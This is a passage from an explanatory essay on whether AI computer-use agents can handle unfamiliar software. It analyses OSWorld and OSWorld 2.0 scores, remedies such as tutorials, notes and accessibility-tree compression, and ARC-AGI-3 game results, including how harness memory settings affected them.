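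Errors in OSWorld make small differences in scores hard to interpret. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of tasks. In one, the agent must find hire cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the scoring program also requires a noon pick-up time that the instruction doesn't mention. In another, the agent must zoom out "a little bit", but the program accepts a spreadsheet shrunk to 10% of its size. Such errors can fail agents that did what the user asked or pass agents that didn't. Many other instructions are somewhat vague, and working out what they mean is often the hardest part of the task. OSWorld's developers keep correcting such problems, so part of the rise in scores since 2024 may come from the corrections.

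### An hour and a half of work

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, contains 108 tasks that more closely resemble extended office work. A skilled person needs a median of 1.6 hours per task, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the original.

In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, finds receipts in an email account and charges in a bank account, and looks up the employee's details in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should do. Some of the evidence doesn't match, and the agent is supposed to ask the user about it before submitting anything.

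When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than about two hours and 40 minutes. We would expect even an agent that makes few mistakes per step to fail more often on longer tasks, so this drop isn't evidence of unfamiliarity.

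The researchers also studied why agents failed, labelling each attempt by whether the agent reached the difficult part of the task and whether that part stopped it. Clicking, typing and coding were rarely the main problem. Agents forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. They did worst when the outcome depended on hidden state, which is information that wasn't in the instruction and that they had to find and keep up to date. They devoted less than 7% of their effort to recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

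An alarm that is saved but switched off is a small example of hidden state. An agent trained on thousands of clock apps may correctly predict what the switch does and still lose track, 200 steps later, of the fact that it never checked the switch. It isn't clear that training on more kinds of interface would help. Longer practice tasks might help if the agent were rewarded only for finishing them correctly.

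### What 73% meant

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 seemed to rise sharply within two months. At the end of August, Cross (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* that Sai, an agent from the company Simular, had a "success rate" of 73%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 70.57% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.57%. Cross took this to mean that an agent could handle about three-quarters of the tasks without human help.

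These figures are partial scores. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, such as whether the agent entered the right amount or attached the right receipt. Epoch AI explains that the partial score is the average share of checkpoints an agent passes, and the strict score is the share of tasks in which it passes all of them. The 20.6% from June is a strict score. Opus 4.8's partial score was already 54.8%.

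Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, gives Sai's strict score as 28.25%, which means it finished about 28 of every 100 tasks. To average 73%, it must have passed about 62% of the checkpoints in the rest. This is real progress, but partly correct work may still have to be redone, such as an expense claim with the wrong amount.

Several systems have both scores. The figures below for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 come from the *OSWorld 2.0* page run by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's partners. Those for Sai and Fable 5.1 come from Steel.dev.

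| System | Partial score (%) | Strict score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7 | 27.3 |
| Sai | 73.0 | 28.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | 68.3 | 31.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9 | 41.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | 77.7 | 44.3 |

The two results for Opus 5 differ by 13 points on the strict score despite using the same effort setting, and Snorkel AI doesn't explain why. Steel.dev warns that the benchmark's June and August releases have different tasks and grading, and that Anthropic changed both for its run of Fable 5.1. Some developers also use only the offline part of the benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a partial score of 72.6% on that part and no strict score. Comparisons between developers are therefore unreliable, but the strict score has clearly risen a lot since June and may have doubled.

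The latest results are for a new version, OSWorld 2.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists partial scores on the offline part: 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the rise comes from the new version or settings, since Astra's own score rose about seven points.

Anthropic doesn't list strict scores, but we can roughly estimate Fable 5.2's. If it passed 60% of the checkpoints in the tasks it didn't finish, as Opus 5 did in its higher result, it finished about 73% of the tasks. If it passed 80% of those checkpoints, it finished about 47%. A stronger agent may well come closer to finishing the tasks it fails, so the lower figure isn't implausible.

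### Solved, or far from solved?

People disagree about what this record shows. In July 2026, Steelman Labs published *Computer use is far from solved*, and in September, Leon Furze published *Computer Using AI is Solved*.

The July verdict matched the evidence of its time, when the best strict score from the benchmark's developers was 20.6%. By September, models were much stronger, and "solved" was a fair description for short tasks in common software, since agents were completing more of OSWorld than the students had. It was premature for long tasks, because even a leading agent, Fable 5.1, left more than half of the work unfinished. Its strict score of 41.7% was among the best available. The scores from OSWorld 2.1 have further weakened the July verdict, but they can't establish the September one because they don't include strict scores.

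Neither verdict shows whether wide training has taught agents the general structure of software. The websites in OSWorld 2.0 imitate the behavior of existing email, banking and chat services. Its developers released the tasks, the websites and recordings of agents attempting the tasks with the benchmark, so anyone can now train on this material or on something similar. On the coverage view, agents trained this way will get better at the benchmark's 108 tasks, whether or not they could cope with an expense system in which the Submit button deletes the claim.

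## What helps an agent in software it has not seen?

Developers can't train an agent on every program it will open, but they can help it when it meets a new one. Whichever help works suggests what the agent lacked. Suppose an agent leaves the keypad app's new alarm switched off. If one sentence about the switch fixes the failure, the agent was missing a fact about the app. If it still can't hit the switch after reading that sentence, the failure has a cause other than missing knowledge.

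### Tidying the list of controls

An accessibility tree lists the names and roles of an interface's controls, so it should help an agent that recognizes controls only by their appearance. Takeshita and colleagues tested this with the open model Qwen3-VL-32B on 358 OSWorld tasks. They gave the model two attempts at each task, with up to 15 steps per attempt, and counted the task as complete if either attempt succeeded. The model completed 7.0% of the tasks using screenshots and 15.6% using the tree.

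The tree has flaws of its own. It includes elements the user can't see, lists some visible ones twice under different roles, and leaves out the shapes and colours of icons. It also depends on developers to label their controls, and they often leave icons unnamed or give them misleading names.

Takeshita and colleagues built A11y-Compressor, which rewrites the tree in three stages. First, it compares the tree with the one from the agent's previous step. If new elements have appeared on an otherwise unchanged screen, it treats them as a dialog and separates them from the page behind. Next, it removes duplicates, shortens long text, and gives the centre of each element instead of its top left corner, which is a riskier place to click. Finally, it groups the remaining elements into regions by function, such as the app launcher and the main content.

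With the rewritten tree, the model completed 20.7% of the tasks, about 18 more tasks than with the original, and had 22% as much text to read. The changes to the tree helped only in combination. Grouping by function comes closest to showing the agent what things are for, but on its own it lowered success to 13.4%. Separating dialogs alone also lowered success, and the clean-up alone made no difference.

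The regions also rely on rules that the researchers wrote for particular applications after studying 145 screens, so an agent in a new app would have no such rules until somebody wrote them. Trees without this reorganisation don't close the gap between apps either. The agents that Tran and colleagues tested received a filtered tree with every screenshot and still did much worse in new apps. A tree can list the keypad app's tick as a button called "Save" without showing that the saved alarm stays off.

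### Pressing every button in advance

*InfraMind* gets that missing information by experiment. It runs the software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose entire state it can save and restore. It saves the state, clicks a control, and has a model describe what the control does by comparing the screens before and after the click. Then it restores the saved state and tries the next control. It repeats this on every new screen it reaches. In the keypad app, it would find that the tick adds an alarm whose switch is off.

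The system skips controls that resemble any on a list of dangerous controls. This matters because restoring a virtual machine can't take back an email already sent from it.

In a second stage, the system generates typical tasks for the software, practises them, and stores the sequences of actions that worked. When a user gives it a task, it looks for a similar stored sequence and uses it to plan.

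The researchers tested both stages on ten tasks in OpenDCIM, a program for managing data centres, with three attempts at each. Qwen2.5-VL-32B succeeded in 36.7% of attempts without either stage, 50.0% after exploring the controls, and 83.3% with the stored sequences as well. Most of the gain, 33 of 47 points, therefore came from knowing how to combine controls rather than knowing what each one does. A smaller, 7-billion-parameter model went from 23.3% to 80.0% when it could consult what the larger model had learned, so it had mostly lacked information. But ten tasks is a very small sample, and some of the practice tasks may have closely resembled the test tasks.

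### Checking the manual against the program

Most software comes with instructions, which should save an agent some of this experimenting. *TutorialGUI* (Fu, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) used the official tutorials for six scientific programs, including ChimeraX, which displays molecules, and GRASS GIS, which analyses maps.

A model first reads the tutorials and extracts skills and facts. A skill has a goal, conditions that must hold beforehand, values that the user can change, a list of steps and an expected result. The facts go on "Knowledge Cards". One card explains why the orbital data in Celestia, an astronomy program, become outdated.

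Tutorials written for people often leave out steps that seem obvious, so in the next stage, called Replay, an agent performs each skill in the real program and fills in the missing steps. A model checks the screenshots for the expected result, and the system discards any skill that fails three times. It then starts from the skills that work and looks for operations that could come before them, after them or in their place. For example, from a skill that gives a molecule a solid surface, it considered making the surface transparent or drawing it with dots. Each new skill has to pass the same check.

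When an agent receives a task, it selects up to two skills and one card to read. Its weights never change. Three models attempted each of 169 tasks three times, and their success rates were an average of 19.45 percentage points higher with the skills and cards. GPT-5.5 rose from 19.9% to 48.2%, Kimi-K2.5 from 9.2% to 24.3%, and Qwen3.8-Max from 30.4% to 45.3%.

Fu and colleagues also measured GPT-5.5's success with different kinds of help:

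| What GPT-5.5 could consult | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.9 |
| Passages from the tutorials | 24.6 |
| Cards and unchecked skills | 25.9 |
| Cards and checked skills from the tutorials | 29.9 |
| Cards and all checked skills, including discovered ones | 48.2 |
| The same cards without skills | 32.4 |
| The same skills without cards | 41.1 |

The tutorials are public web pages, so these models had probably trained on at least some of them. Giving GPT-5.5 the relevant passages added less than five points, while skills discovered in the program added 18. An agent can therefore fail in software whose manual is in its training data, and giving it the manual may not be enough to fix this. In GRASS GIS, unchecked skills from the tutorials lowered success from 12.7% to 6.9%, while the full library raised it to 49.0%.

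The cards are the clearest evidence that the agent lacked facts about the software, because they added 12 points without containing any procedures. The effect of skills is harder to interpret, since a list of steps also does some of the agent's planning. But planning help alone probably doesn't explain it. The general plans that Tran and colleagues gave their agents, written without seeing the app, raised success slightly in some categories and lowered it in others.

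In Lean 4, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, GPT-5.5 completed two of 26 tasks with the full library and one without it. Fu and colleagues suggest that the gains may depend on the difficulty of the tasks, the model's ability in each field and the quality of the tutorials. In Lean, learning the interface may be easier than writing the proofs. The last 40 skills that the system added to the library also made no difference to the average.

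Training can still achieve more than a good library. Fu and colleagues cite a 9-billion-parameter agent, trained partly by reinforcement learning, that averaged 55.2% in the same six programs. Its developers tested it under different conditions, so this score is only roughly comparable with the 48.2%.

### Keeping notes on a new app

Many apps have no tutorial worth reading. Guo and colleagues' system, CoAdapt-GUI, has the agent learn from its own practice instead. It combines written notes with small weight updates, which did little by themselves in the experiment described earlier.

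Each note gives the situation it applies to, a procedure, the mistakes to avoid, and a way to check that the task is complete. The agent starts with notes from other apps in the same category. A filter rejects notes that mention an app's name, the labels on its controls or positions on its screen, because these could mislead the agent in other apps. A note from the dial app might pass the filter if it reads "create the alarm, set the time, save it, then check that it is on". In the keypad app, the final check would prevent the usual mistake.

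The agent then attempts practice tasks in the new app with several versions of the notes, starting from the same state each time. A separate model compares the successes with the failures and proposes a revision, whose rating depends on the results of later attempts. Meanwhile, training adjusts a small set of added weights with the group method described earlier, but compares only attempts that used the same notes. Otherwise, it might reward the agent's actions for an improvement that came from better notes.

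Guo and colleagues ran two tests, the first on kinds of task that the agent had practised and the second, called AndroidWorld Plus, on new kinds. The figures are success rates in percent:

| Version of the agent | Same kinds of task, 5 new apps | New kinds of task, 13 new apps | The 7 of those 13 apps in unfamiliar categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.1 | 38.6 | 29.4 |
| Notes from other apps | 28.8 | 43.3 | 29.4 |
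| Weight updates only | 37.5 | 40.0 | 25.5 |
| Notes from other apps and from practice | 35.0 | 48.1 | 31.4 |
| Notes and weight updates | 45.0 | 52.9 | 34.3 |

When the agent had practised the same kinds of task, weight updates helped slightly more than notes, adding 10.4 points compared with 7.9. When the tasks were new, the notes added 9.5 points and the weight updates only 1.4. The notes seem to have contained information that was also useful for other tasks in the same app.

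In the second test, notes from other apps added 4.7 points, notes from practice added 4.8, and weight updates added 4.8, for a total gain of 14.3. Guo and colleagues warn that the last figure doesn't isolate the effect of the weight updates, because the two versions of the agent collected different practice attempts. The notes may also have made the training more effective. In Chrome, the agent earned no reward for 11 rounds, so it had no rewarded attempts to learn from. In round 12, it earned an average reward of 0.25 over four attempts with a revised set of notes, but still earned none with the original notes.

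The first test has only 48 tasks, so the combined system's advantage over weight updates alone (45.0% against 37.5%) is between three and four tasks. The 37.5% also comes from an earlier study, not a new run under the same conditions.

The system helped least in apps from categories that the agent's earlier training had not covered, although the agent most needed help there. Success in those apps rose by 4.9 points, or two to three tasks out of about 50. The practice also took many attempts, up to 160 per app in the second test. Each attempt needed a program to judge whether it had succeeded, which someone who installs an obscure clock app won't have.

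### Commands instead of clicks

An agent can also avoid an unfamiliar screen by typing commands, but simply giving it a command line may make it perform worse. In *HybridCUA*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen3.5-9B a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard, and its average OSWorld score fell from 38.8% to 18.4%.

They then fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 sessions, some using only clicks, some only commands, and some both. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning. To find out which tasks suited commands, they had a larger model attempt each task 16 times each with clicks, with commands and with both. During training, a successful attempt earned one point, plus a bonus of 0.1 if the agent had used commands on a task that suited them or avoided them on one that didn't. The agent lost points for each command that failed to run.

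The trained model scored 53.6%, while a copy given much the same training with clicks alone scored 50.4%. The command line therefore accounts for only about 3 of the 15 points gained. It mainly made the agent faster, cutting the average task from 22 steps to 14.

Most of this training used the same applications as the test, so its results are weak evidence about new software. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more informative comparison. The researchers had a coding agent equip 16 desktop programs with about 400 ready-made commands, using existing commands where it could and writing the rest. A larger model then completed tasks in these programs with both clicks and commands, and the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on its successful sessions.

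Eight of the 16 programs appear in OSWorld. The untrained model completed 24.2% of 244 OSWorld tasks. Training on the eight programs outside OSWorld raised this to 27.4%, and training on all 16 raised it to 40.2%, so practice in other software produced only a fifth of the full gain. The larger training set also contained more sessions, which may explain part of the difference. But the result resembles those for phone apps, where skill carried over only partly.

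The training taught the model to work around the interface with commands but hardly improved its use of the screen. When Shi and colleagues took the commands away, the fully trained model completed 23.4% of the tasks and the untrained one completed 21.7%.

GPT-5.5 did not need such training. Shi and colleagues designed a separate set of 160 tasks to require both methods, but GPT-5.5 had the highest score of the six models using only commands. On OSWorld, the commands helped it complete only three more of the 244 tasks.

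Commands can help only in programs that accept them. An agent can also get a command's name or rules wrong, as Claude Code did with Headscale.

### Where did the PowerShell come from?

HybridCUA's fine-tuning included only Linux command lines. When Chen and colleagues tested the model on Windows, it issued commands in PowerShell, the Windows equivalent. They suggest that the model had learned when to use a command line, and that this carried over to Windows even though the commands were different.

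The model must have learned the PowerShell commands from something other than its fine-tuning data, because nobody could work out Get-ChildItem, the standard PowerShell command for listing files, from the Linux command "ls". It most likely learned them in pretraining, since the public web is full of PowerShell scripts and manuals. It seems to have applied a newly learned habit to commands it already knew. That is generalisation beyond its fine-tuning data, but it isn't evidence that the model can go beyond all its training data.

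The evidence that using the command line helps is weak. The model trained to use both PowerShell and clicks scored 36.0% on 154 Windows tasks, while the original model scored 32.0% using only clicks. The difference is about six tasks, from one run of each model. It could come from the command line or from the extra training in general, because the comparison includes neither the original model with PowerShell nor the copy trained only on clicks.

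A better test would use an invented command language, with a short manual written after the model's pretraining had ended so that the agent couldn't be remembering the commands. Researchers could then see whether the agent used the commands where they would help.

### How much of the failure was missing knowledge?

One way to compare the remedies is to ask what share of an agent's failures each of them removed.

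| Remedy | Failures before (%) | Failures after (%) | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganised accessibility tree | 84.4 | 79.3 | 6% |
| Checked tutorials, average of three models | 80.2 | 60.7 | 24% |
| Notes, new kinds of task | 61.4 | 51.9 | 15% |
| Notes and weight updates, new kinds of task | 61.4 | 47.1 | 23% |
| Notes and weight updates, unfamiliar categories | 70.6 | 65.7 | 7% |
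| Exploration and stored sequences in OpenDCIM | 63.3 | 16.7 | 74% |

The first three remedies helped the agent complete more tasks without changing its weights. The weights alone therefore don't determine what the whole system can do, which counts against the strong claim about whole systems. Some of the failures were due to missing knowledge about the application, since supplying it removed them.

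Outside the small OpenDCIM test, at least three-quarters of the failures remained. We can't attribute all of these to a lack of understanding, because an agent may know what to do and still miss the button, lose track of a long task or find the subject too hard. Some may also be due to knowledge that the tutorials and notes didn't contain. These experiments don't separate the causes.

None of the tests involved software that breaks its own conventions. In the altered dial app, a manual written before the swap would make matters worse, because an agent following it would press OK. The agent would have to discover the swap for itself, much as it would have to discover the rules of a game nobody had explained.

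## Can agents work out an interface whose rules are unstated?

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games without instructions. Each game is an unfamiliar interface. The player sees a screen and has a few controls, but has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. François Chollet, one of the foundation's founders, designed the first ARC test in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills rather than how much it already knows.

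The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game uses some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing happens between the player's turns, so quick reactions don't matter. An AI model receives each screen, or frame, as text, and the original prompt contained little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

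The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas about the world, such as that objects persist, things fall and some objects pursue goals. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them with at most half the length of two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

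Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses another 55 games, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet. It keeps a further 55 fully private for its annual competition. The public games are easier, and the hidden ones use different mechanics by design.

### A screen of unlabelled controls

The public game s5i5 resembles software with its labels removed. The player clicks controls to lengthen, shorten or rotate coloured mechanisms elsewhere on the screen. The first click is a guess, but comparing the frames before and after it shows what the control does. For example, clicking the cell at (59, 11) might lengthen the mechanism in colour 14. After enough clicks, the player knows what the controls do and can start to plan.

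ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reproduces notes that OpenAI's model wrote during this game. One line, "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)", matches three operations to the positions of the controls that perform them. On the eighth level, the model planned several changes in order: "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The notes record what each control does and where it is, but not its appearance. These functions and positions make up much of the game's semantic structure, and the model had to discover them by clicking.

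### How actions become a score

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The human baseline for a level is the number of actions that a middling finisher took, such as the third-best of four or five. A level's score is then

(baseline actions / agent's actions)²

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. An agent that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 would get 1%. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions.

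Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice the baseline number of actions on the third, which earns a quarter of that level's weight, and never finishes the fourth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 25%.

Under these rules, an agent could score 30% by finishing every level slowly or by playing the early levels well and then getting stuck. An agent that scores below 1%, however, must have left most levels unfinished. ARC Prize stops an agent once it has taken five times the human number of actions, so an agent that finished every level just before that limit would still score about 4%.

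A score of 100% is also more than most people would get. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the official logs that the average tester scored 48%.

### From under 1% to 100%

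Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the models the foundation tested at release, at 0.50%, and eight months later a model got everything right. The scores below are all for the semi-private games. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model includes in its visible replies. The provider adapter, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists as a separate condition, also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long conversations.

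| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by July | 1.5 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

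The later standard scores come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on the results the foundation announced on December 4. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon and 97.72% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but these scores must come from the adapter because they are far above the models' standard scores. The foundation also changed the standard condition slightly around the time of the Opus 4.8 test, rewording the prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

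With the standard harness, the score rose eightfold in two months, from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%. Many people compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those two figures come from different harnesses.

Many recent models still score near the bottom. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% and an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6%, although it solved 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier test with static grid puzzles. A model can evidently be good at inferring a rule from a few finished examples without being good at finding one by acting.

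The competition has separate rankings, and entrants must run their systems offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. ARC Prize describes Tufa Labs' entry for an earlier milestone prize, in June, as a small open model that played by writing and running Python.

### An agent that forgets its own reasoning

Much of the difference between the two columns comes from how much of a game the models could keep in memory. OpenAI traced Sol's low score to two causes in the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 40 frames at most. One level of the public game vc33 takes people around 50 actions, so a model could lose its first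 observations of that level before finishing it.

OpenAI reran Sol with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had solved more than the first level under the official harness.

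ARC Prize responded, according to The Decoder, that official scores use one standard set-up, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. By September, it had decided to publish both kinds of score. The standard harness tests whether a model can work out a game and also whether it can decide what to write down, since its notes are its only memory of its earlier reasoning. It is reasonable to want an agent to do both, but the adapter is the better test of whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar interface, because a person who presses a strange button normally remembers why.

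Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort fit this explanation. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". With the standard harness, it scored 35.2% on "none" but only 17.5% on "low". Perhaps the model reasons in its visible reply when private reasoning is off, and the standard harness keeps that reply, whereas on "low" it reasons privately and that reasoning is lost. Scores rose again at higher effort, reaching 62.7% on "max".

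NVIDIA (2026) reported a bigger effect with AVO, a coding agent it had built to speed up software for its graphics chips. AVO gives a model a lasting memory, tools for writing and running code, and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. When NVIDIA ran AVO with Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, it finished all 183 levels of the 25 public games and scored 100%. NVIDIA compares this with a baseline of 30% for the model alone.

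The 30.16% baseline comes from different games, though. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports it as the model's official score, and the foundation never ranks models on the public set. AVO therefore had both a better harness and easier games, and we can't tell how much each contributed to the 70-point difference. To show that a perfect public score requires no skill, the foundation also released a program that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people had made.

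### What the low scores meant

In spring, people judged the models by their scores. The Decoder reported that the test's creators saw results below 1% as a sign of how far AI systems were from human-like adaptability. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* then examined 160 attempts by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* treated the analysis as an explanation of why both models scored below 1%.

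The models may well have made those errors. But a model that can't remember the plan behind its previous move will look confused however much it can understand. OpenAI writes that Sol, too, "didn't appear too bright" before the settings were changed. The taxi model failed in a similar way when it lost track of its position on long rides, even though it had learned its map.

The foundation had some evidence of this at launch. On a variant of the public game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University that let the model search its history by running code. The report concluded that neither the model's ability to see the frames nor the test's format was limiting its performance. On another game, bp35, the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The harness's designers had worked with three of the public games, and the report took the uneven results as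 evidence that hand-built strategies don't carry over between games.

Memory doesn't fully explain the scores either. Sol with both settings scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra with much the same settings scored 99.9% on the harder hidden ones, so something about the model improved too. A low score on an interactive test shows that a particular combination of model and harness failed. An experimenter would have to give the model a usable memory and see whether it still failed before blaming the failure on a lack of understanding.

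### Does this refute the strong claim?

The games look like a direct counterexample to the strong claim that an agent can't succeed outside its training distribution, whatever it reads or tries. The foundation designed the games to be new, kept the test set hidden, and didn't tell the models any of the rules. Astra solved almost all of the games by trying things out.

With the adapter and on its highest setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. An agent can plan that efficiently only if it can predict what its actions will do, so Astra wasn't relying on blind trial and error. That method can still make some progress in such games. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition scored 12.58% using a small network that predicted which actions would change the screen but had no representation of a goal.

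Astra did some of this predicting in tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run code. It first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added one for combat and one for the patrols. It used another program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. This comparison is the independent test of understanding that the general argument requires, and Astra made it unprompted.

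Other developers have built the same habit into their harnesses. The one that Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the recorded moves, and plan inside it. Combining Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it scored 98.98% on the public games. (If Opus 4.8 got less than 80 on a game, Fable 5 played it again and the better score counted.)

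### Practice on similar games

The most serious objection is that the developers may have trained their models on games like these. The foundation believes this happened with its earlier tests. Its report describes how a developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, for millions of puzzles if necessary. One sign of such training is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colours in its reasoning, even though its prompt didn't mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour.

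The same method would work for ARC-AGI-3. A program can check whether a player has won a level, so developers can generate similar games and reward success automatically. The 25 public games came out in March, and scores rose from under 1% to nearly 100% by September. That timing is consistent with targeted training, but also with a general improvement at long tasks, which models showed on other tests that year. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI used to train Astra.

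A smaller risk is that the test games themselves leaked. Each time the foundation tests a commercial model, the semi-private games pass through the provider's servers. The competition avoids this because entrants' systems run offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading entry built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The agent tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts, which it can reread after its context fills up. Its best submission scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, and none of its weights were trained on the test games.

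Competition entrants can still prepare for this type of game, so although their results remove the concern about leaks, their agents may have trained on similar games. Frieder also trained some weights by reinforcement learning on recorded attempts, and one submission switched to those weights partway through its run.

Even if Astra had practised on a million similar games, it wouldn't know what the control at (59, 11) does in a hidden game unless that game closely matched one it had practised. It would be familiar with coloured grids and would have learned to find out what controls do by trying them. The structure view predicts that varied training can teach this method, which is very different from remembering what familiar controls look like. So the objection leaves open how far from its training data Astra went, but it doesn't support the view that the agent has learned only appearances.

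### What the games have in common

The hidden games also use the same grid and the same few actions as the public ones, and all of them rely on ideas such as objects, walls and gravity. The hidden games are arguably inside the training distribution if it includes everything that can be made from those elements.

Any test would have this problem, since a game that shared nothing with what a player already knew would be unplayable for people too. Defining the training distribution to include every game built from basic concepts would keep the strong claim true, but the claim would then rule nothing out, as happened with the unit distance proof.

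The foundation's view changed over the year. In its March report, it wrote that models "remain bound to task-specific training" and that human reasoning isn't limited by knowledge of a field in the same way. It acknowledged that models could do well wherever they had enough knowledge and an exact way to check answers. A determined enough developer could create both for these games, so Astra's success doesn't strictly contradict the March view. But the foundation had also expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, which turned out to be wrong for the strongest models.

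In its September post, which Chollet reviewed before publication, the foundation says that Astra "clears this bar", meaning that it can work out causal models of new games and reach goals without specific instructions. The foundation calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not treat it as proof of general intelligence, noting that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite endings. It is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says will test whether models can create new ideas.

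### What the adapter adds, and what it costs

A model deserves less credit if its harness supplies knowledge about the games, as some harnesses clearly do. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that Google's small Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about the same games. This is a good demonstration that one agent can teach another, but Gemini didn't have to discover the rules.

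The provider adapter is different because its two functions, keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations, are general features that OpenAI offers for any task. It carries the model's own work on the current game from turn to turn. Outsiders can't read that reasoning, so they can't rule out that it contains something else. But Fable 5.2 still scored 81.2% on the standard harness, which doesn't preserve the reasoning, and that result alone contradicts a claim that success is impossible.

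The costs are high. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. Human testers cost the foundation about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. Cost matters to anyone deciding whether to use such an agent, but it doesn't change whether the agent succeeded. It also varies with the approach. Opus 4.8 cost more than $10,000 to run and scored 1.5%, while Frieder's entry played for nine hours on a single graphics card.

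When an agent operates software, the number of actions it takes may matter more than the cost of its reasoning, because an agent that needs hundreds of trial clicks to learn a program will do some damage along the way. Astra needed about half as many actions as people did.

### Video games and other screens

Other games suggest that the ability isn't confined to coloured grids. OpenAI says Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ends. But the game is a sequel, and the effect of each card is written on it. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, a Gemini-based agent from November 2025, plays 3D games by viewing the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It can carry out instructions in some games it wasn't trained on. Those games are more visually complex than ARC-AGI-3, and in that way closer to real software, but SIMA 2 gets much more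 help, because a person tells it what to do and many 3D games share the same basic controls.

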